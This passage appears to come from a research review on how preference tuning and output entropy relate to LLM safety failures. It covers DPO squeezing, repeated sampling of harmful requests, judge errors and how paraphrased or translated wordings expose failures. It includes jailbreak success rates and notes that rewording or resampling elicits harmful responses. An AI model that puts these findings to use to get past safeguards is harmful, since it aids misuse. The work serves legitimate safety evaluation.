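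The two sides were partly measuring different things. The early dissenting results were based on next-token probabilities, while Kirk and colleagues compared complete summaries. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that the effects of supervised finetuning and reward-based training on diversity depend on whether it is measured from token predictions or complete outputs. A model could have many plausible next words at each step of a story and still end every story the same way. The early results are therefore best read as evidence that RLHF doesn't always narrow the next-token distribution, and as weak evidence about whole responses.

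### Narrowing that spreads to other questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, examined how training on some mathematics questions changes the answers to others. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. One training set had 7,500 fairly easy questions and another had 3,840 harder ones.

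During each pass through the training set, the model produces n answers to every question, so after t passes it has made nt attempts at each one. Song and colleagues compared these attempts with the same number of answers sampled from the original, untrained model. They counted how many questions each model had solved at least once and how many different final answers it had given.

The comparison works because a question the model always gets wrong provides no training signal, like a prompt that always fails. If questions had no effect on one another, the model would keep answering its unsolved questions exactly as the original model did, so training could never make it perform worse than the original.

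In practice, the trained model gave fewer different answers to questions it had not solved. It solved questions faster than the original model at first, but eventually it had solved fewer with the same number of attempts. Song and colleagues call this the *transfer of diversity degradation*. They attribute this to the model learning to concentrate on one answer to questions it solves, which also reduces the variety of its answers to questions it has not yet solved.

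The trained and original models left different questions unsolved, and these may have differed in difficulty. This weakens the count of different answers as evidence, but not the count of solved questions, which supports the same conclusion.

For harmful prompts, the corresponding worry is that training on plain requests teaches the model to settle on one response to each prompt, disguised or plain. If the model nearly always complies with a disguised request, its responses to that request would become more uniform but no safer.

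Song and colleagues didn't test this, and the analogy is weak in at least one important way. The correct answer to one mathematics problem is usually wrong for the next, but a refusal is suitable for nearly any harmful request. If refusal carries over to disguised requests along with the tendency to settle on one response, training on plain requests could make the model safer on disguised ones. Preference rewards also differ from right-or-wrong marks because a reward model can score one harmful answer slightly above another. Training on a prompt with no safe samples can therefore still change the model, perhaps for the worse.

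### How lowering one response can raise another

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. This gap can widen even if both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected one falls further. Some other response must then become more likely, and the pair contains no information about which one it should be.

To see where the probability can go, start with the downward push alone. Suppose a model chooses among a few responses with probabilities $p_i$, which a softmax computes from scores. A training step of size η that lowers the log-probability of response k reduces that response's score by $\eta(1-p_k)$. It also raises the score of every other response i by $\eta p_i$, so the responses that were already likely get the largest increases. For any two responses that training did not reject, the ratio changes as follows:

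$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p_i}{p_j} \times e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}.$$

The more likely of the two always gains probability relative to the other. Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect* in their work on DPO. In the example below, η is 1 and training rejects an uncommon harmful answer to a prompt that also has a more common harmful answer.

| Response | Before | After one step | After two steps |
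|---|---|---|---|
| Common harmful answer | 60% | 71% | 81% |
| Refusal | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Refusal in other words | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Rejected harmful answer | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |

Although training only penalized a harmful answer, the total probability of harmful answers rose from 65% to 81%, and entropy fell from 1.49 bits to 0.87. If a refusal had been the most likely response, the same training would have made the model safer.

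The squeeze is worst when the rejected response was already rare. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that pushing down a rejected response always raises the most likely of the other responses. The less likely the rejected response was, the more the top response gains and the more the rest lose. Pushing down a common response frees enough probability to raise several others. If the rejected answer above had started at 60%, and the other three at 25%, 10% and 5%, one step would have raised all three, to 36%, 12% and 6%. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses in reinforcement learning. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes pushing down rejected responses as a normal part of preference learning that becomes destructive only once those responses are already very unlikely, and it weakens the push at that point.

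DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the toy model, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every response outside the pair, so the scores of those responses don't change and the preferred response always gains probability. In a real model the cancellation is incomplete. Once the two responses diverge, each later token of the rejected one follows text that the preferred one doesn't contain, so the downward push there has no matching upward push. Responses also share internal features, so a push on one moves others.

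Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied those shared features. They call it *likelihood displacement* when preferred responses become less likely during training even though the loss goes down. To rule out complications, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to versions of "Yes".

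Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a vector h, and each token z has its own vector $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on the pair moves h in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The score of any other token then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle.$$

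"No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of their shared meaning. The difference can point towards an unrelated token or one with the opposite meaning. This kind of displacement can make a previously rare response more likely, whereas squeezing strengthens whatever was already most likely. In principle, such displacement could turn a prompt that almost never failed into a failing prompt.

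### Safety training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried the method on safety. They used DPO to make two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most of them. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, the model wrote two responses and a judge labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose between them.

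The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The only goal of the training was to make the models refuse, so it involved no trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The pairs of responses used in training caused this. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to another very similar one, as with "No" and "Never", and some of the probability went to compliance. A lack of variety can therefore undermine safety training directly, because a model that nearly always responds in the same way supplies few pairs that contrast a safe response with a harmful one.

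To find the worst pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the preferred response to get $H_{+}$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_{-}$. The score is

$$\langle H_{+}, H_{-} \rangle - \lVert H_{+} \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised finetuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. DPO on a set of human-labelled responses from a range of other models didn't cause the problem either.

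These results are from 2024 and from small models, and developers have since had time to adopt the fixes. Razin and colleagues measured refusals, so a harmless response that didn't refuse would have counted against the model. A fall of 41 points is hard to explain by such responses, and the paper gives examples of unsafe prompts that Llama refused before training and complied with afterwards.

### Safety training that reduced harm

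DPO can work well with better contrasts in the data. In *PLOT*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 4,000 harmlessness examples from a version of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, that had been supplemented with ChatGPT responses. They compared ordinary DPO with their own method, PLOT, which adds a term to the loss. The term measures how much probability the model would have to move, and how far, to match a target that favours tokens common in preferred responses and rare in rejected ones.

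The experiments tested each model on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the simplest attack, another model wrote one prompt for each request. The most effective attack was an automated jailbreak method that had many rounds to improve each prompt. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Original model | DPO | PLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generated prompt per request | 28.9% | 8.1% | 3.8% |
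| The same test, only the 100 requests that come with added context | 50.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Most effective jailbreak method | 47.2% | 30.1% | 26.8% |

DPO removed almost three quarters of the successes in the simplest test and about a third under the strongest jailbreak. PLOT removed more in both cases. Zhu and colleagues found the same ranking with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the strongest jailbreak still succeeded against the PLOT version of Qwen 40% of the time. Both methods also lowered the small Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 17.9% to 13.6% with ordinary DPO and to 14.1% with PLOT.

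Results like these rule out the strong claim that preference tuning leaves harm unchanged. They are weaker evidence about failing prompts because they are averages. If the average failure rate is 8.1%, at most 16.2% of prompts can be failing prompts, since each of those fails at least half the time. But an average of 28.9% sets no minimum on the share of failing prompts. If the original model resembled case B, it had no failing prompts, and a loss of entropy could have produced the whole improvement.

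Su and colleagues found that ordinary DPO clearly lowered the average attack success rate on AdvBench under greedy decoding. Sharpening the model's probabilities can't explain this, because it doesn't change which token is most probable at each step and so can't change a greedy response. For some prompts, training must have replaced a harmful greedy response with a harmless one. Preference tuning can therefore change which prompts fail, and it does so by changing which responses the model favours.

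### The missing measurement

None of these studies tracks both the variety of responses and their harmfulness on the same harmful prompts. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues measured variety but not harm, while Razin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured refusals or harm but not variety. Song and colleagues tracked questions through training, but used only mathematical ones.

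A direct test would estimate p(x) and output entropy for a fixed set of harmful prompts at every training stage. Prompts that fail 20% of the time at the start and almost never at the end would fit either explanation, since lower entropy and a learned preference for refusals would both reduce their failure rate. Prompts for which a harmful response is clearly the most likely one at the start would be more informative. If those prompts become safe, training has taught the model to prefer other responses. If they fail more often as their entropy falls, the improvement in the average failure rate has come from prompts that failed less often at the start.

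The Olmo 3 checkpoints would make such a study practical. There are four, the pretrained model and the three stages of the Instruct line, so sampling 100 responses to each of 400 prompts from every checkpoint would take 160,000 responses. For a prompt that fails half the time, 100 responses give a standard error of 5 percentage points. That many responses are enough to distinguish a prompt that fails 70% of the time from one that fails 30%, but too few to estimate failure probabilities well below 1%.

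## Repeated sampling of the same harmful requests

Several research groups have run part of this test on finished models. They send each harmful request unchanged many times, which gives a direct estimate of p(x).

### Twenty responses to each request

*The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 plainly worded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance (some information, with caveats or warnings) or full compliance.

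The study's *stability index* is the share of a request's responses that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI}(x) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N},$$

where N is 20 and $n_c$ is the number of responses with label c. One request for copyrighted content drew 11 partial answers, 7 full ones and 2 refusals, for an index of 0.55. The study calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree.

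Like entropy, the index ignores which response is the common one. Twenty refusals score 1, and so do twenty harmful answers.

| Model | Mean index | Requests whose label ever changed | Responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Gemma was the steadiest model and refused least often. Qwen 3 refused most often, and its labels changed on the most requests. The paper raises the possibility of a tradeoff between steadiness and caution. Four models are too few to establish one, but they show that ranking models by steadiness can give a different order than ranking them by caution.

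On average, labels changed across seeds and temperatures for 24.9% of requests, though some changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the figure to 11.4%, and counting them as full compliance, the stricter scoring, lowers it to 17.8%.

### Requests that always, sometimes or never fail

Four models and 876 requests make 3,504 pairs of a model and a request. In 454 of those pairs, or 13%, at least one response complied fully. For each of them, *The Instability of Safety* estimates how many draws it would take on average to get the first full compliance, which is 1 divided by the compliance rate. The median was 2, so about half of the 454 pairs had a compliance rate of at least 50%. For 69% of them the figure was 5 or less, which means a rate of at least 20%. This gives a rough breakdown of all the pairs:

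| Full compliance over 20 responses | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 87% |
| Less than 20% of the time | 4% |
| 20% to 50% of the time | 2.5% |
| At least 50% of the time | 6.5% |

Among the failures that 20 draws could reveal, failing prompts were about as common as occasionally failing ones, and they produced most of the harm. Even if every pair in the bottom row complied only half the time and every pair in the two middle rows was at the top of its range, the bottom row would account for about 60% of all fully compliant responses. Concentrating the model's probability further would tend to make the failing prompts fail more reliably.

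Gemma's results imply that it never refused some requests. Partial and full compliance made up 21.5% of its responses, but only 18.4% of requests received more than one label. Even if Gemma never refused any of those requests, the other 3.1 points must come from about 27 requests that got the same non-refusal label all 20 times. Prompts like those in case A therefore exist, but they are a small minority. In all four models, requests with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable, so requests that always drew full compliance were probably rare.

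The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. These requests had a mean index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. Requests containing words such as "hack" or "bomb" were more likely to get stable refusals, though the correlation was weak (0.18). A model may respond inconsistently to requests for song lyrics but consistently to requests about weapons, so the overall rates probably overstate how often models respond inconsistently to more dangerous requests.

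All of these requests are plainly worded, and the split could be very different for disguised requests like prompt B or for larger models. The four models had also finished training before the study began, so the results can't show which failing prompts were already failing before preference tuning.

### Steadier responses at lower temperatures

Varying the temperature can test the effect of concentration without retraining. *The Instability of Safety* compared the five responses drawn at each temperature with one another and found a mean index of 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1.0. Llama's labels changed on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at 1.0.

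Lower temperatures made decisions more consistent but, if anything, increased full compliance with harmful requests. The lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, came at temperature 1.0. In the analysis of Llama alone, 5.9% of all responses complied fully. Each of the four temperatures accounted for a quarter of the responses, so the other three must have averaged nearly 7%.

The paper attributes the low rate at temperature 1.0 to less coherent text that doesn't address the request. If that is right, the extra randomness made the model less competent, not more careful. The result still doesn't support the idea that steadier responses are safer.

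The formula for two possible responses shows that responses can become more consistent without becoming much safer. Suppose 90% of prompts fail 2% of the time at temperature 1, and the other 10% fail 80% of the time. The average failure rate is 9.8%, and two responses to the same prompt get different labels 6.7% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the failure probabilities become 0.04% and 94%. Two responses now get different labels only 1.2% of the time, but the average failure rate is still 9.4% because the increase in failures on the second group offsets most of the decrease on the first.

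Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar separation in about 322,000 responses from nine models. As the temperature rose, the more vulnerable models changed their decisions much more often, even where the average attack success rate moved only modestly. The rate of changed decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0.

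Other results are mixed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used about 90 prompts and found that the failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. But the study counts incoherent text as a failure, and 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses at temperature 0 were gibberish, so much of the drop may be unrelated to harm.

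Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They ran the 440 unsafe prompts of SORRY-Bench on models based on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no discernible difference. Many of the Llama models had been finetuned further on ordinary instructions, and some of these fulfilled more than 70% of the requests. With so many failing prompts, the two-response formula predicts that a higher temperature would reduce harm. The Llama result fits better with the earlier example, in which one stock refusal competes with many differently worded harmful answers and a higher temperature takes probability away from the refusal.

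### Failures that take thousands of draws to appear

If a model fails on a request 1% of the time, twenty responses will usually include no failures, and most failures in well-trained models may be rarer than that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 and one greedy response to each of 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own trained judge. None of the requests used a jailbreak.

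| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With only a few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After about 1,000 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to more requests.

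These figures are the best evidence so far that low entropy helps. The greedy response was harmless for most of the requests in the right-hand column, so a model that always gave its greedy response would never fail on those. Llama-3.1-8B would then fail on about five of the 313 requests. It would fail on those five every time, but always giving the greedy response still looks better overall on this set of plain requests.

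Olmo-3-7B had the fewest failures, and Karouzos and colleagues measured a loss of about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity in the same line of models. The loss of diversity could explain the low failure rate, but the safety data in the model's training could explain it just as well. Angell and colleagues tested only the final model, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

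A smaller study found a similar pattern in an older model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, none succeeded. They then drew 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, and scored the results in several ways:

| How the study identified a success | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
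|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B as judge, scoring how specific and convincing the response was | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The absence of a refusal, which the first row measures, can mean little, because some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The manual review is closer to what people mean by harm, but it relied on one author's subjective judgment. Nguyen and colleagues also did not validate the Qwen3 judge independently.

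They hypothesize that alignment may suppress harmful responses without excluding them. A success rate over 100 draws can't identify p(x) for each request. The 50% figure could mean that half the requests fail fairly often and the rest never do, or that all 50 fail about 0.7% of the time. No request succeeded in the single-response test, so it is unlikely that many of the requests are failing prompts.

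### How judge errors inflate rare failures

A judge that makes occasional mistakes can measure a failing prompt well and a rare failure very badly. Let t be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly calls harmful. The measured failure probability is then

$$p_{\text{measured}}(x) = t\,p(x) + f\,\big(1-p(x)\big).$$

With t at 90% and f at 1%, a true failure probability of 50% is measured as 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true probability of 0.1% is measured as 1.1%, about eleven times the true value. In that case, more than 90% of the responses the judge labels harmful are harmless.

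The problem gets worse when one harmful label is enough to mark a request as a failure, because each extra draw is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate over 50 draws would mark about 39.5% of requests as failures even if no response was harmful. Under the same assumption, a false alarm rate of only 0.01% would mark 63% of requests as failures at 10,000 draws.

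The Olmo result limits how often the judge can have raised false alarms in the experiments by Angell and colleagues. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's responses, or the total would have been higher than 17.9%. If the judge had the same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B, most of its 74.0% would remain after removing false alarms. But a judge's error rate can vary from model to model.

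*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable such judges are. It ran 100 HarmBench requests on four models, mostly under jailbreaks, and used the StrongREJECT judge with effectively the same cutoff as Angell and colleagues. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses the judge had flagged as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 of these as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, though the percentages printed beside the counts, 78% and 22%, appear to be swapped. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the flags were false. The share of false flags may be lower for plain requests, because jailbreaks can distort a model's text in ways that lead to judging errors, but the result is a reason to treat the 74.0% as an upper estimate.

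Judges can have high overall agreement but still often disagree about which responses comply. In *The Instability of Safety*, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B both labelled 35,005 responses from two of the models and agreed on 89.1% of them, but most of that agreement was about refusals. Claude labelled 2,915 responses as full compliance. Llama gave the same label to only 1,417 of those and labelled 940 as refusals.

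The judge can also create instability by itself. Responses can vary even at temperature 0, because small rounding differences in parallel computation can change the text. Llama gave five identical responses at that setting for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Claude gave different labels to Qwen 2.5's identical responses for 9 of those 154 requests, so at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge. Most of the instability seems to be real, however. When the study kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though that filter may also have removed real borderline cases.

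Requiring more than one harmful label per request is an easy way to reduce false alarms, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends something similar. With 50 draws and a 1% rate of independent false alarms, the share of safe requests wrongly marked as failures drops from 39.5% to 9% if the test requires two harmful labels, and to 1.4% if it requires three. However, the test will then miss more of the very rare failures.

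### How many responses a test needs

The number of responses to sample per request depends on the purpose of the test. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three. For Llama, the label of a single response matched the most common label among all 20 for 92.5% of requests, and the majority label of three responses matched it for 95.1%. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, the label of one response matched the majority label of five for 90.3% of requests, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0.

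These figures measure how well a test finds a request's usual label, which is nearly the same as finding the failing prompts. A handful of draws does this reasonably well. Estimating a failure rate takes more draws. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 draws per prompt.

Finding rare failures is much more expensive. If draws are independent, a test needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

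| Failure probability | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

By the same calculation, a request that passes all 20 times could still have a failure probability of almost 14%. So some of the 87% of pairs that never drew full compliance in 20 responses probably fail occasionally.

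## Statistical models that separate prompts, wordings and random draws

Repeatedly sampling one exact prompt can't show what happens when someone words the request differently, because a model may refuse one wording every time and comply with another. Whether a test records a failure therefore depends on the request, its wording, and the random draw of the model's response, and lower output entropy acts on the random draw.

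### Splitting a failure rate into three parts

Write r for a request and w for its wording. Together they make a prompt with failure probability p(r, w), and averaging over wordings gives the request's average failure probability, q(r). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into two parts, as Miller does, and counts changes in a prompt's formatting as noise alongside the random draws. Applying the same rule twice separates the wording from the draws:

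$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_r\big[q(r)\big] + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}_w\, p(r,w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{r,w}\big[p(r,w)\,(1-p(r,w))\big].$$

The score s is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The three terms measure variation between requests, between wordings of the same request, and between draws from the same prompt.

Since s is always 0 or 1, the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the average failure rate. If a loss of entropy shrinks the last term and leaves m unchanged, the sum of the other two terms must grow by the same amount. Each prompt becomes more predictable, while the differences between prompts increase.

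In case A all the variation was between prompts, and in case B it was all between draws. In case C, every request has ten equally common wordings, of which nine never fail and one always does. A test with one random wording per request again finds about 10% of responses harmful. As in case A, drawing more responses to the same prompts doesn't change this result, and lower entropy doesn't help. Testers can tell the two cases apart only by trying new wordings of the same requests.

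### New wordings without random draws

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) largely isolated the effect of wording in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models at temperature 0, putting each request in a standard English wording and four others with the same meaning, including a paraphrase and a translation.

Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests were safe in the standard wording but failed in at least one of the others. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers ran the standard wording five times on two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request that had been safe became unsafe, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in text. On the same two models, the other wordings exposed new failures on 6.2% and 9.2% of requests.

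Temperature 0 suppresses variation between draws, so the experiment can't show how large that variation is compared with variation between wordings at ordinary settings. It does show that failures can depend on the wording when repeated draws agree. *The Instability of Safety* found that repeated draws at temperature 0 mostly get the same label, but this doesn't mean a new wording will get that label too.

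No wording was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared four alternative wordings with the standard one on each model, and only six of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant. In five of those six, the alternative wording produced less harm. An average over requests can therefore stay flat or improve while different requests fail.

The choice of request also mattered. A request that failed in at least one of its five wordings failed in about 53% of them on average. If failures in different wordings had been independent, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed at least once, but only 12% to 28% did.

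Testing more wordings or more draws gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Random mistakes probably don't explain much of the result here, because the judge could have made them on the repeated runs too, and those runs produced no new failures. A judge that misread one particular wording could still inflate the result. But the judge agreed closely with a human annotator, and nearly as closely on responses to the non-English wordings as on responses to the English ones.

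### An effective barrier for each request

Zhou and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show how training changed the three parts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives a partial comparison. It uses harmful requests from AdvBench to fit a statistical model meant to explain how attack success grows with the number of attempts. Each request appeared in many variants, and the tested model gave many responses to each variant.

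The *effective barrier* of a request is minus the logarithm of its average failure probability:

$$E(r) = -\ln q(r).$$

The barrier is zero for a request that always fails and 0.69 for one that fails half the time. Each increase of 2.3 in the barrier makes failure a tenth as likely.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the mean barrier is 0.72 in the base model, which has had only pretraining, and 4.40 in the instruction-tuned model. The spread, meaning the standard deviation across requests, is 0.32 in the first and 1.76 in the second. Converting the barriers back to failure probabilities gives the following:

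| Request | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Two spreads easier than typical | 92% | 41% |
| Typical | 49% | 1.2% |
| Two spreads harder than typical | 26% | 0.04% |

Training lowered the failure rate in every row, but by very different factors. The top row's failure rate is 3.6 times the bottom row's in the base model and about 1,100 times the bottom row's in the tuned model. This ratio grew even though the gap between the two rates shrank from 66 to 41 percentage points.

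Biroli treats the barriers as roughly normally distributed. On that assumption, the tenth of requests with the lowest barriers accounts for about a sixth of the base model's failures and nearly two-thirds of the tuned model's. The tuned model's average failure rate is about 5%, four times its rate on a typical request.

Training must have made safe responses more likely on many prompts that used to favour harmful ones, because a fall in entropy alone would have left the overall average failure probability near one half. With the base model, nearly half the requests have an average failure probability above one half. If training had only pushed each prompt towards its more likely outcome, as in the two-response formula, most of those requests would have ended up failing almost every time. In the fitted model, fewer than 2% of requests remain above one half after tuning.

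Biroli's fitted constants also allow a rough calculation of the three-way split:

| Source of variance | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Which request | 10% | 30% |
| Which wording | 7% | 20% |
| Which draw | 83% | 50% |

After training, the share of variance due to random draws fell to about half. If training had divided every failure probability by ten, that share would have been about 99%, because a failure that is rare on every prompt occurs mostly by chance. More of the remaining variance depends on the prompt, and drawing less varied responses can't remove that part.

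The constants also show how much the failure rate can vary between wordings of a single request. For a typical request to the tuned model, more than half of the wordings fail on less than 0.1% of draws, while about a tenth fail on more than 5%. The average failure probability for the request is about 1%, but few of its wordings have a probability close to that.

### Predicting failure before any response

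If the wording sets the risk of failure, some trace of that risk should be present in the model before it draws the first token. Biroli tested this by trying to predict how much more or less often a variant fails than the average variant of the same request. The predictions came from a *probe*, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe explained 69% of the variance in that quantity (an R-squared of 0.69) on requests it had not seen in training. Its best R-squared on other models was 0.70 for the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 0.19 for Gemma-2-9B. Measurement noise explains some of Gemma's low score. With 32 responses per variant, the estimated failure rates were so noisy that even a perfect probe could have reached only about 0.44.

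The probe had no predictive power at the model's first layer, where the vector still represents only the input token. Its accuracy rose through the later layers, so the information it uses comes from the model's processing of the prompt. In the models where the probe works, much of the difference between wordings is determined before sampling begins.

The fitted model also splits the barrier into one part for the request and one for the variant. In tests of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at several temperatures, the request's part stayed constant and the variant's part grew as the temperature fell. Lower temperatures therefore made failures rarer, which supports the case for low entropy on prompts that fail occasionally. Under the same law, lowering the temperature never raises the probability of failure, but under the two-response formula it does for prompts that fail more than half the time. This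 experiment is a poor test of that difference, because even a request two spreads easier to make fail than typical failed only about 14% of the time on that model.

### How much the barriers depend on the judge

Most of these barriers rely on Granite Guardian, an automated judge that raises many false alarms. In a blind audit of 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a person agreed with only 14% of Granite's "harmful" flags, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier, a stricter judge. But HarmBench missed more harmful responses. Of those that at least one judge had flagged, it flagged 30% and Granite flagged 85%.

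False alarms again distort the rarest failures most. On the 20 requests that were hardest to make fail, only 2 of 97 responses that Granite alone flagged were harmful. Such errors make high barriers look lower, so they can also make the spread look narrower.

When Biroli counted a response as harmful only if both judges agreed, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model's mean barrier rose from 4.40 to 6.74 and its spread from 1.76 to 2.25. Under these stricter labels, the typical request fails about 0.1% of the time, and a request two spreads easier fails about 11% of the time instead of 41%. Requests still differ widely, but the easier ones no longer fail nearly half the time. There is no matching result for the base model, so the comparison before and after tuning relies on Granite's labels alone.

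The same judge can give very different results depending on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried twelve versions of a judge's prompt and found that DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of about one unit in barrier terms.

Biroli adjusted the strength of the variants for each model, aiming for a median failure rate of roughly 1% to 5%, so the tuned model's 1.2% is partly a result of that choice and is not its failure rate on plain requests. The base and tuned 7-billion-parameter models received variants of the same strength, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the base model answered only 100 requests and the tuned one 400.

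Some models also had narrower spreads, with Gemma at 0.69 and the smaller Qwen model at 0.55, compared with 1.89 for Llama. The Qwen model's narrow spread seems to depend on the measurement, because it rose to 1.40 when both judges had to agree. There is no result for Gemma under this stricter rule. The study doesn't include a matching base model for either Gemma or the smaller Qwen model, so it can't show whether tuning widened their spreads.

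All five models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. "Instruction-tuned" covers both supervised finetuning and preference tuning, so the results can't show which stage raised or widened the barriers. The study also left out paraphrases, so its wording term covers a narrower range of changes than Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

The barrier model describes the whole range of requests, but a developer may care most about the few prompts that fail most often. Jones and colleagues use a much smaller test to forecast how often those prompts will fail. They call the highest failure probability among n prompts the *worst-query risk*. Because this is a maximum over prompts, the rare event is a user sending the worst prompt, which may then fail on almost every draw.

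Their method converts each failure probability into a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\big(-\ln p(x)\big),$$

which rises as failure becomes more likely. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the score exceeded by only one prompt in n grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger sets.

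The main experiment covered 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The failure it forecast was usually a particular harmful answer or an important word in it, because a model's probabilities for fixed text take little compute to calculate. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

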